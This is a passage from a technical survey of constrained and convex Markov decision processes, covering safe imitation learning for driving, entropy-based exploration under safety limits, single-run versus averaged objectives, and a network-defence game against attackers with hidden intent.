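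Zhou and Li prove that the final policy meets the safety requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. This performance guarantee is weak because the algorithm may return the starting policy. On the grid, the algorithm did much better than that minimum. The learned policy's chance of entering the unsafe area was 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%.

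Another experiment used a standard balancing task, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans by at least 20° while the cart is too far out on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe.

| Policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
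| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

In the pole-balancing task, the safest policy is to let the pole fall. In another task, a car had to reach a hilltop within 66 steps while obeying speed limits near the edges. Imitation alone broke the speed limits with a probability of 69.2%. Capping this probability at 20% reduced it to 4.9%, but the car never reached the top.

For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li built the transition model from sampled data, so the safety guarantee applies to that model and not to the simulator. The model checker also needs a list of all states. Their largest grid had 4,096 states, far fewer than any useful description of traffic would need.

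### An expert who speeds 40% of the time

Ying and colleagues present safety-aware apprenticeship learning as their first example of a constrained convex MDP:

maximise −dist(λ, λ_E)
subject to ⟨c, λ⟩ / (1 − γ) ≤ d, the flow equations, and λ ≥ 0.

In this version of the fast-or-slow problem, going fast means breaking the speed limit. The expert speeds 40% of the time, but the learner may speed at most 30% of the time. If the learner speeds with probability p, its score is minus half the squared distance between (p, 1 − p) and the expert's (0.4, 0.6), which equals −(p − 0.4)². The learner must maximise this score subject to p ≤ 0.3. The score rises until p = 0.4, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.3.

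With a penalty weight μ, the learner instead maximises −(p − 0.4)² − μ(p − 0.3). The slope is zero at p = 0.4 − μ/2, so μ = 0.2 gives p = 0.3. This is the only optimum at that weight because the squared distance is curved, whereas with an ordinary reward the right weight left all policies tied. If the distance were not squared, every p from 0 to 0.4 would tie at the right weight.

A fixed penalty can therefore work for imitation, but its size has to be chosen for the particular expert. With μ = 0.2, the copy of an expert who speeds 50% of the time would speed 40% of the time, which is above the 30% limit. The copy of an expert who speeds 20% of the time would speed only 10% of the time, although the limit would allow it to match the expert. An explicit limit would hold the first copy at 30% and keep the second at 20%.

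Ying and colleagues describe the safety limit in this problem as a limit on expected total cost, whereas Zhou and Li limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The two are equivalent if the first unsafe step costs 1, all other steps cost 0, costs are not discounted, and the state also records the time and whether the agent has already been unsafe. But Zhou and Li search only among deterministic policies that ignore this record. Averaging two such policies generally gives a randomized policy, so the set of policies they allow is not convex. Their paper supports the need for a safety limit on imitation, but it does not solve the problem in the form the theory assumes.

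### Learning the limits from safe drivers

The methods described so far require someone to state the safety limit. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer it from drivers who all respect the same limits but have different goals, such as turning left or right.

Learning a common penalty can provably fail. Suppose two drivers may each go fast at most 30% of the time, and a fast step gains the first driver 1 and the second driver 2. For a policy of going fast 30% of the time to be optimal, the first driver needs a penalty of exactly 1 and the second a penalty of exactly 2. At a penalty of 1, the second driver would always go fast. Inferring a reward from a single driver is no safer, because any reward that makes the 30% policy optimal must value fast and slow steps equally, which makes "always fast" optimal too.

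The method does not estimate the drivers' rewards. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, so each limit is linear in the feature expectations. If two drivers' feature expectations satisfy a linear limit, so does every weighted average of them. A policy is therefore safe if its feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

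Suppose one driver speeds 30% of the time and never tailgates, another tailgates 20% of the time and never speeds, and a third does neither. The hull is a triangle containing a policy that speeds 15% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time, but not one that speeds 30% and tailgates 20%. Two separate limits would allow the excluded policy, but the demonstrations are equally consistent with a single limit on the combination of speeding and tailgating. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is certain to be safe. This caution can look odd, since the hull excludes a driver who never speeds if every driver in the data speeds at least 10% of the time.

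The sides of the hull are linear inequalities, so they can be used as constraints in an ordinary constrained MDP with any new reward. If the demonstrations are optimal for sufficiently varied rewards, the hull grows until restricting the agent to it no longer reduces the agent's reward.

Lindner and colleagues tested this at a simulated four-way intersection with computer-generated demonstrations. The learned limits kept the car safe throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations the car also earned high rewards. The limits still worked when the car had to go straight but the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and when aggressive traffic replaced defensive traffic. Cars trained with methods that inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances. The optimiser sometimes found no policy within the learned limits, and the car then waited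 before the intersection.

The method depends on safe demonstrations. A single driver who speeds 40% of the time would extend the hull to 40%, and the inferred limit would then allow more speeding than the true limit of 30%.

### Imitation in current driving research

Lu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. They train a policy to maximise a cumulative reward plus a weighted term that is higher when the policy is more likely to take the expert's recorded actions. The reward is a penalty for coming within a metre of other vehicles or the edge of the road. The results below are for training on the hardest 10% of situations. They count a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

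| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all situations | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method reduced failures in the hardest situations by 38% compared with adversarial imitation. Across all situations it was no better, and it covered less of the route. The other vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react to the car. The researchers classified 40 of the combined method's failures. In 15 of them, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the original driver had been.

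Lu and colleagues use only penalties and name an explicit safety constraint as future work. Their problem isn't a convex MDP either. Suppose one policy rarely reaches a junction but copies the expert there, while another reaches it often and does something different. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that mostly departs from the expert at the junction, so its imitation term can fall below the average of the two original policies' terms, which can't happen with a concave function.

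More recent work often reverses the roles of imitation and reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy in simulation against copies of itself. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of a model cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving.

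When driving among recorded human drivers, the cars caused a collision in 0.6–0.7% of 10,000 test scenarios, compared with 2.1% without human data. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. Collisions above 15 mph fell from roughly 50 to about one, but the cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. The imitation model scored highest for realism despite causing more collisions than the cars trained with human data, so similarity to human traffic was not a reliable sign of safety.

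Cars trained without human data also reached their goals in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for cars trained with it. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the difference to discounting, which makes an early arrival worth more, whereas people usually just want to arrive on time.

Their KL penalty is a real example of a convex goal. It compares λ(s, a) with what λ would be if the agent spent the same time in each state but acted like the human model. Both are linear in λ, and the KL divergence is convex in the two together. This holds for one agent that sees the full state while the other drivers' behaviour stays fixed. In self-play the other drivers keep learning, so the convex theory does not cover the whole training process. Safety enters only through the penalty for collisions and leaving the road, with no explicit limit.

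Large camera-based driving models also combine imitation with rewards. *CLEAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to correct the path that a pretrained model proposes, and *SimWAM* (2026) applies rewards directly to the part of the model that generates the path. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driver by reinforcement learning in simplified worlds built from driving logs, then teaches a camera-based model to copy the driver's paths.

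Some smaller studies set explicit limits. *Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the example of the speeding expert. It imitates aggressive, normal and conservative drivers from German motorway recordings, with an expected-cost limit on following the car ahead by less than one second. The limit mattered only for the aggressive style, where the penalty weight stayed above zero and the imitation was least exact. But the reward compares each action with a fixed prediction of what a human would do, so this is an ordinary constrained MDP. The limit is also soft, because the car brakes only after the gap has become too short.

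*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) enforces a hard limit by removing forbidden actions. Its simulated car learned from a driver that ignored the German keep-right rule, yet it never broke the rule in testing and was only slightly slower. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates imitation steps with steps that move the network's actions towards the safe set. On a racing task, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1%, and lap times were no slower. Using a penalty instead, at its best weight, left about six times as many violations as this method.

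Explicit limits can also rule out an expert's best driving. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a driver who brakes hard because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The demonstration exceeds a limit on acceleration, but gentler braking would violate the limit on distance to pedestrians. In a toy simulation with only the acceleration limit, the learned policy stayed within that limit but hit pedestrians more often than the expert did. With both limits, there may be no permitted action in such a situation, and the usual assumption that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin then fails.

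## Matching a target state distribution while exploring safely

Imitation requires demonstrations. A designer who has none may still know how an agent should divide its time, for example evenly over all the places it can reach. State-marginal matching trains the agent to match that target distribution. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) uses it to let an agent explore before it has a task. A robot that has practised moving a block all over a table should later need less time to find the particular spot that earns a reward.

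### The objective

Let λ(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, which is the sum of λ(s, a) over all actions, and let p\*(s) be the target share. Lee and colleagues measure λ(s) over runs of fixed length, without discounting, and minimise the KL divergence

KL(λ ‖ p\*) = Σ λ(s) log( λ(s) / p\*(s) ),

where the sum runs over all states. It equals zero if the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. Since it is convex in λ, this is a convex MDP, and no fixed reward can single out a target that only a random policy reaches.

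Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of log p\*(s) − log λ(s), which looks like a reward. If the target for a state is 50% and the agent spends 80% of its time there, the reward for each step in that state is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. If the agent spends only 20% of its time there, the reward is +0.92. But the reward changes whenever the policy does, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise it directly. Without the second term, the reward would be fixed, and the agent would head for the state with the largest target share and stay there if it could.

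### Why the agent keeps its old policies

Lee and colleagues replace λ(s) in the reward with a density model q(s), a separate statistical model that estimates how often the agent visits each state. Training repeats three steps:

1. Fit q to the states that all the policies so far have visited.
2. Train a new policy with the reward log p\*(s) − log q(s).
3. Add the states that the new policy visits to the store.

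At the end, the agent doesn't use the newest policy alone but draws one of the stored policies at random for each run.

Suppose the agent should divide its time equally between two rooms, and the first policy goes left. If q is fitted only to this policy, it might assign 99% probability to the left room and 1% to the right. A step on the left then earns −0.68 and a step on the right +3.9, so the next policy goes right. Fitting a new q only to that policy reverses the rewards, and the third policy goes left again. The policies can alternate forever, each as bad as the first. Fitting q to the first two policies together gives each room 50%, so both rewards are zero, and choosing between the two policies at random meets the target.

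This is another form of the changing reward of Zahavy and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues also derive it from a game. One player picks the policy and the other picks q. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each respond only to the other's latest move keep cycling through the same moves. Under a rule called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, and the averages converge.

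Lee and colleagues use the same argument to explain a weakness of curiosity methods, which reward an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. Once the agent can predict everything, the bonus is zero and the final policy has no reason to explore. Earlier policies may have covered most of the environment, so keeping them would help these methods too.

One test of state-marginal matching used a small grid of two hallways with a "noisy TV" at the crossing, a state where the outcome of a move can be made more or less random. State-marginal matching converged to a uniform distribution over the grid, while the other exploration methods favoured a noisy state. Without averaging, the policy and the density model kept swapping between the left and right halves of the grid.

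### A simulated arm and a real robot hand

The larger tests used a simulated robot arm with a block on a table, and a three-fingered robot hand that turns a handle. For the arm, the target distribution was uniform except that it gave little weight to states where the block had fallen off the table, and favoured small movements close to the block. After a million steps, the arm covered its states at least as evenly as with earlier methods. When it then searched for unknown goals, its success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and it matched that method's success rate in a quarter as many episodes. Without averaging, this advantage disappeared, so averaging seems to matter more than the choice of exploration bonus.

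The robot hand learned in simulation to cover all angles of the handle evenly. It then turned a real handle further in both directions than a hand trained with a standard algorithm that randomises actions. In another test, it learned on the real hardware in about nine hours. These results are good evidence that even coverage is a useful goal outside a simulator, but neither test included a safety limit.

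### Maximum entropy as a uniform target

If there are S states and the target gives each a share of 1/S, the divergence becomes

KL(λ ‖ p\*) = log S − H(λ), with H(λ) = −Σ λ(s) log λ(s).

H is the entropy of the state distribution, so matching a uniform target means maximising entropy. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues had already studied this goal in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) and listed other target distributions as a variation. They prove that entropy, like cumulative reward, is concave in λ but not always in the policy.

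Their algorithm, like Zahavy and colleagues' later method, keeps a mixture of policies and trains each new one using the gradient of the objective as its reward. When the objective is entropy, this reward would be infinite in an unvisited state, so they add a small constant inside the logarithm.

For a goal whose gradient changes smoothly, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best score grows like 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. For entropy, the added constant makes it grow like S/ε² instead. The guarantee also requires each round's policy to be nearly optimal for that round's reward, which nobody can promise for a neural network. Hazan and colleagues' tests were small. In one, as the mixture grew, a simulated four-legged robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

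### One dangerous state in three

An agent that maximises the entropy of its state distribution visits dangerous states by design, because its objective rewards visiting states it has rarely visited. If it can move freely between three states, one of which is dangerous, it maximises entropy by spending a third of its time in each, including the dangerous one.

If the dangerous state may take at most 10%, the other two should share the remaining 90% equally, at 45% each. The entropy then falls from 1.10 to 0.95. Avoiding the dangerous state altogether would lower it to 0.69, so the agent uses its whole allowance, as in a constrained MDP with an ordinary reward.

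A penalty weight can produce the same split. If the agent maximises H(λ) − μλ(danger), the best share of time in danger is e^(−μ)/(2 + e^(−μ)), which is 10% at μ = log 4.5 ≈ 1.5. At that value of μ, the problem is equivalent to matching the target 45/45/10. Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states a small target share, which in effect sets a fixed penalty.

A target share for the dangerous state expresses a preference, but only an explicit limit caps the time spent there. The two approaches give different results when the agent can't reach the target. Suppose every visit to one of the safe states leads to at least one step in the dangerous state. The closest match to 45/45/10 then has the agent in danger about 24% of the time, because spending too little time in that safe state also counts as a mismatch. With an explicit limit of 10%, the best split is 80%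 in the other safe state and 10% in each of the remaining two.

### Constrained entropy maximisation

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add such a limit to entropy maximisation. Their problem is

maximise H(λ) subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d,

where c_t is the safety cost at step t of a run of T steps. They don't discount the costs, because an electric car that runs on a battery can't discount the energy it uses late in a trip. The limit is still an expected-cost limit, and it is linear in the undiscounted λ.

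A density model is hard to fit when a state consists of dozens of numbers, so CEM estimates entropy from distances. For each visited state it measures how far away the k-th nearest other visited state is. Large distances mean that the agent has spread out. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, compares its average total cost with d and adjusts the penalty weight:

μ ← max(0, μ + step size × (average cost − d)).

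The method then changes the policy to raise the estimated entropy minus μ times the cost, stopping before the state distribution moves too far from the previous one. The policy update uses discounted costs because they are less noisy, while μ is adjusted using the undiscounted totals. Yang and Spaan justify this for runs much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, where the two costs are roughly proportional.

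The analysis of CEM also shows that if every round's policy is within ε of the best one for the current penalty weight, the weight ends up near the right value, with an error that grows like √ε. That condition is hard to meet because entropy isn't concave in the policy, so training can get stuck. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* therefore classifies CEM as a heuristic method.

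Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, ranging from a flat map with a central hazard to a robot car task with moving obstacles and a 56-dimensional state. MEPOL, which maximises entropy without a safety constraint, explored very well in all five but broke the safety limit. Two safe methods that randomise actions met the limit but left much of the safe area unvisited in several environments. Only CEM ended with both good coverage and an average cost within the limit.

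They then used the learned policies as guides for agents with an actual task, such as pushing the right button.

| Guide | Reward on the new task | Safety while learning it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Explores without a limit | High quickly | Little better than no guide |
| Safe but hardly explores | Lower than with no guide | Very safe |
| CEM | High quickly | Within the limit |

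These results support exploring under a limit as preparation for a later task. However, CEM raises its penalty weight only after the average cost has exceeded the limit, so the agent may have to behave dangerously before it learns not to. Training a real machine this way requires a simulator for the first phase, or a safety filter like the one on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor.

### A penalty that grows with the violation

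*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, from April 2026, covers more general limits and proves more about the final policy. It maximises the entropy of state-action pairs, H(λ), subject to g(λ) ≤ 0 for any smooth convex g. The limit can be an average safety cost or a maximum KL divergence from a reference policy. Its method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), has no penalty weight that adapts during training. Instead it maximises

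H(λ) − β max(0, g(λ))²,

where β is a fixed number. In the three-state example, g is the share of time in danger minus 0.1. A small excess costs little, but the cost of each further bit of excess rises in proportion to the excess itself. At β = 10 the best share of time in danger is 15.1%, at β = 100 it is 10.7% and at β = 1,000 it is 10.07%. The penalty never quite enforces the limit, because at exactly 10% it has no effect at all. A designer who needs 10% can set the limit slightly lower.

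Each round of PGP takes one batch of runs. The algorithm counts visits to estimate λ and computes a temporary reward for every state-action pair, which for a limit on average cost is

−log λ(s, a) − 1 − 2β max(0, g(λ)) c(s, a).

The first term favours rare pairs, and the last term discourages costly pairs while the agent is over its limit. The algorithm then uses the same batch of runs to make one small change to the policy in the direction that raises this reward, and starts again. It returns the last policy, so it doesn't need to store a mixture.

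The paper proves that this last policy gets within ε of the best permitted entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, both on average over the randomness in training. Ying and colleagues' earlier method has a guarantee only for averages over training rounds, which can hide violations. The newer guarantee requires up to about 1/ε⁶ runs, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. According to the paper, the true requirement is probably lower.

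The proof covers finite problems and assumes that small changes in λ correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. The paper verifies this for a policy with a separate, bounded parameter for each action in each state, when every state can be a starting state. The proof also assumes that some finite penalty weight gives the value of the best permitted policy. According to the paper, this holds for linear limits if at least one policy meets them, even if it only just meets them. But a total ban on the dangerous state in the three-state example is an exception, because the entropy gained per extra moment there grows without bound as the share of time there approaches zero, so no finite weight is enough. For such a hard limit, it is simpler to remove the forbidden actions.

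The researchers compared PGP with Ying and colleagues' method, which adjusts a penalty weight during training. They tested both methods on a grid world with a safety limit and on a cart that must swing up a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. The table shows the share of policies from late in training that met each requirement.

| Requirement | PGP | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
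| Grid: excess of at most 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Grid: excess of at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart: excess of at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Cart: excess of at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Cart: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

With the adjusted weight, the policy kept crossing back and forth over the limit, so its quality depended on when training stopped. PGP was not sensitive to β once β was large enough to enforce the limit. A larger β mainly slowed training, which took about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100 in the grid world.

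In a third test, a simulated point had to explore while staying close to a reference policy that always steers towards the centre. It covered the area more evenly as the permitted KL divergence increased. This is a constrained convex MDP in the full sense, because the goal and the limit are both nonlinear in λ. The proof doesn't apply to the cart or the point, because their states are continuous. Like Yang and Spaan's environments, all three tests are simulated control problems, and none involves driving, cybersecurity or finance.

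### The average run and the single run

All these methods score the distribution averaged over many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) object in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that an agent often gets only one or a few runs, and that the average can be good even when every run is bad.

In an environment with two states, A and B, each run starts in either state with equal probability, and the agent can stay or switch at each step. If it always stays, half of the runs spend all their time in A and the other half in B. The state distribution averaged over runs is even, so this policy has the maximum state entropy under the theory, even though each run visits only one state and has zero entropy. Tossing a fair coin at every step or always switching also gives an even average distribution, so all three policies have the same entropy under the theory.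 However, the average entropy of a ten-step run is 92% of the maximum with the coin and 100% with constant switching.

The entropy of state-action pairs, which PGP measures, would be higher for the coin toss here because it uses both actions equally. But it would still be the same for always staying and always switching.

The problem is worse with a safety limit. In the three-state example, an agent could pick one state at the start of each run, with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and stay there. It would have the ideal λ and meet the limit, but it would never explore, and it would spend one run in ten entirely in the dangerous state. In the mixtures of Lee and colleagues and of Hazan and colleagues, the agent also draws one policy per run, so if each stored policy covers only one region, each run does too.

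Mutti and colleagues compare f(E[λ̂]) with E[f(λ̂)], where λ̂ is the distribution of visits in the runs that actually take place. The two are equal when f is linear, as it is for cumulative reward and expected-cost limits. When f is concave, the average score of single runs can't exceed the score of the average distribution, by Jensen's inequality, and is often lower.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, choosing the policy by the wrong score costs no more than

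4LT √( 2S log(4T/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of runs that count, T their length, S the number of states and L a bound on how steeply f can change. The bound shrinks only like 1/√n, so 100 times as many runs make it ten times smaller. It is also very loose. For two states, ten steps, one run and δ = 0.05 it is about 207L, although the scores of two distributions can never differ by more than 2L. It takes more than 10,000 runs before the bound rules anything out.

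Examples are therefore better evidence that the gap matters. In a three-state exploration problem with runs of six steps, Mutti and colleagues found that the best policy for single runs visited all three states equally often in every run. The best policy for the average across runs chose actions at random, and some of its runs were uneven. In an imitation problem, the policy optimized for single runs matched the expert's distribution exactly every time, while the one optimized for the average sometimes missed it.

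The better policies need memory, because evening out visits across states requires a record of where the agent has already been. The same state can then call for different actions at different times. Mutti and colleagues therefore make the whole history part of the state, which turns the goal into an ordinary reward given at the end of the run. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, so this works only for tiny problems.

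### How large the gap is, and planning for one run

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the gap can remain even when runs never end, although Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades. With long-run averages, the gap vanishes if every policy eventually leads all runs into the same connected group of states. It can remain if runs can end up in separate groups, as they do when the agent always stays in A or B. With discounting, the gap generally remains in either case, because early steps count for more and differ between runs.

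They also prove a lower bound on the gap when f is sufficiently curved. The bound is proportional to the variance of λ̂ between runs and falls like 1/K when the score pools K runs. For example, suppose the agent should minimise the sum of its squared shares of time in two states, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if it spends all its time in one state. A policy of always staying in the same state scores 0.5 on the average distribution, the best possible score, but 1 on a single run, the worst possible. With ten runs pooled, its expected score is 0.55.

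A little noise can remove the long-run gap. If staying fails 1% of the time, every endless run eventually divides its time evenly between A and B. But about 91% of ten-step runs would still never leave their first state, so the noise does little to help a machine with a short task.

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) handle a single discounted run by replacing the history with a running record of discounted visits to each state-action pair. When the run ends, the agent receives one reward, f applied to the final record. The result is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, where the record serves the same purpose as the counter did for the fast-or-slow agent.

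The larger state makes the problem hard to solve. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a smooth convex goal, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof encodes the classic problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a chosen total. At each state, the agent either includes one number or leaves it out.

Their practical method runs a tree search before each step instead of computing a full policy. The search simulates possible continuations from the current state and record, with 4,000 iterations per step in the main tests. The table compares this method with the policy that is optimal for the average distribution. Lower scores are better.

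| Task | Best for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, frozen lake | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, taxi | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, frozen lake | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, taxi | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The tree search did better in five of these six tests and equally well in the sixth. It needs a simulator of the environment while the agent is acting, and the record becomes unwieldy when there are many states. The tests included no safety limit, but the record contains the time spent in dangerous states, so a planner could use it to limit that time in each run instead of only on average.

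## Network defence against an attacker whose aim is unknown

An intruder in a company's network may want customers' payment details or may want to stop the machines that the network controls, and the defender often doesn't know which. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem, and Ying and colleagues cite it for cybersecurity. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, as in apprenticeship learning, but an attacker, unlike an expert driver, has a reason to mislead the observer.

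### A game with a hidden intent

Zhang and colleagues extend the MDP to a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. At the start, the attacker's intent θ is drawn at random from a finite list. Both players know the probabilities, but only the attacker learns the result. At each step, both players see the state and act at the same time, then see each other's action and the new state. The attacker receives a reward R that depends on θ, and the defender loses the same amount. Neither player sees the rewards during the game, so the defender can learn about θ only from the attacker's actions.

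The attacker tries to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₖ is the reward at step k, and the defender tries to minimise it. Both goals are therefore ordinary cumulative rewards.

The paper illustrates the game with a thief and a guard. At each of two steps, the thief goes to a museum or a gallery, and the guard chooses one of them to protect. A theft is worth θ in the museum and 1 − θ in the gallery, and the guard's presence halves the value. The thief has θ = 2/3 and so prefers the museum. One guard, who learned from old records made when θ was 1/3, always protects the gallery. The thief therefore takes 2/3 from the museum at each step, or 4/3 in total.

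Another guard has no records and tosses a coin at the first step. The thief goes to the museum and gets 1/2 on average. The guard infers that the thief prefers the museum, so the guard protects it at the second step, which leaves the thief only 1/3. The thief's total falls to 5/6.

However, this calculation assumes that the thief doesn't try to deceive the guard. By going to the gallery first, the thief gets only 1/4 on average, but the guard then draws the wrong conclusion and leaves the museum open for a theft worth 2/3. The total is 11/12, which is more than the thief would get without the deception. If θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, the guard does best to toss a coin to decide which place to protect first and then, with probability 7/8, protect the place the thief has just visited. The thief then gets 7/8 in total with or without the deception.

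This is still far below 4/3, but the 4/3 applies only because the records are out of date. If the thief had still preferred the gallery, the guard who relied on the records would have kept the total to 2/3.

### What each player keeps track of

Let b(θ) be the probability that an observer assigns to intent θ. After the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′),

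where π is the attacker's strategy and the sum runs over all intents θ′. Suppose thieves who prefer the museum go there first 75% of the time, and thieves who prefer the gallery go to the museum first 25% of the time. A first visit to the museum then raises the probability of θ = 2/3 from 50% to 75%. If both kinds of thief behave identically, the visit reveals nothing.

The value of the game at state s and belief b, v(s, b), satisfies a recursion that Zhang and colleagues call primal. It equals the expected reward of the current step plus γ times the expected v(s′, b′), when the attacker maximises this sum and the defender minimises it. The attacker can use the recursion to weigh an immediate gain against the information it gives away.

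The defender can't use it, because computing b′ requires the attacker's strategy, which the defender doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore construct a dual game, in which the attacker chooses the intent and receives a bonus ζ(θ) for that choice. The defender keeps a list of these bonuses instead of a belief. A dual recursion gives the probabilities for the defender's next action and a new list for each combination of attacker action and next state. The defender then observes which combination occurred and switches to its list. The rule of protecting the last visited place with probability 7/8 is similar, since it depends only on where the thief went, and it holds the thief to 7/8 for either intent.

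Repeating either recursion brings the estimated values closer to the true ones. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs and lists of bonuses, so the algorithm solves a linear program at each of finitely many points and interpolates between them. The concavity of the value v in the belief b is unrelated to the concavity in λ that defines a convex MDP.

### Defence on random attack graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated attack graphs. Each node is a condition, such as access to a particular computer, and each edge is an exploit that leads from one condition to another. The state is the set of conditions the attacker has achieved so far. At each step, the attacker chooses among the available exploits while the defender chooses which ones to block. An exploit always fails if the defender blocks it during that step, and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.8.

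Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes, with 10 possible intents. The games had between 8 and 64 states and between 54 and 676 actions per player, and lasted as many steps as the graph had nodes. In the comparison method, the defender infers an intent from past equilibrium play and then treats it as certain. At every graph size, the attacker earned less on average against the adaptive defender than against this one. The paper plots the reduction but gives no number for it in the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hide its intent for only a limited time before having to act on it.

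The comparison favours the adaptive method, as the outdated records did in the museum, because the attacker's true intent generally differed from what the other defender had inferred. Real networks also have far more than ten conditions.

The attacker's reward in this experiment is

R = value of newly achieved conditions − cost of the attack + cost of the defence.

Since the game is zero-sum, the last term is a loss to the defender. If an exploit would cause the defender a loss of 10 and the attacker is certain to try it, blocking it prevents an average loss of 8, so the defender blocks it whenever blocking itself causes a loss of less than 8. There is no limit on how much the defender may block in total, however much disruption this causes. The paper that Ying and colleagues cite as an example of a convex MDP with safety constraints therefore has neither a nonlinear goal nor a safety constraint.

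### The worst case over intents

The defender in Zhang and colleagues' problem knows how likely each intent is. A defender without those probabilities may instead want the best result under the least favourable intent, and this small change makes the goal concave.

Suppose a defender can guard one of two servers at each step and guards server 1 a fraction p of the time. An attacker who wants payment data causes a loss of 6 at each step that server 1 is unguarded. An attacker who wants to stop production causes a loss of 3 at each step that server 2 is unguarded. The average losses per step are as follows.

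| Share of time guarding server 1 | Loss if the aim is payment data | Loss if the aim is to stop production | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best choice is p = 2/3. As in the fast-or-slow problem, no fixed reward makes this the only optimum. For example, a defender who thought both intents equally likely and minimised the average loss would guard server 1 all the time. Choosing p = 2/3 would minimise the average loss only if the defender gave payment data a probability of exactly 1/3, and then every other p would do equally well.

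In general, if r_θ is the defender's reward under intent θ, the goal is to maximise

f(λ) = min over θ of ⟨r_θ, λ⟩.

Each ⟨r_θ, λ⟩ is linear in λ, so their minimum over θ is concave. At the midpoint of two occupancy measures, each intent's score is the average of its scores at the two measures. The lowest of these averages can't be less than the average of the lowest scores at each measure.

This goal is about as easy to handle as an ordinary constrained MDP, because it can be written as a linear program. One adds a single unknown t and maximises it subject to the flow equations and to t ≤ ⟨r_θ, λ⟩ for every intent θ. One can also see it as a case of the game described by Zahavy and colleagues, in which the player who sets the rewards chooses among the intents.

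Researchers knew of this kind of problem before the term "convex MDP" became common. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (2020) describes an MDP whose rewards an adversary picks from a convex set. It credits McMahan and colleagues with a specialised algorithm, which others have used for robots playing laser tag.

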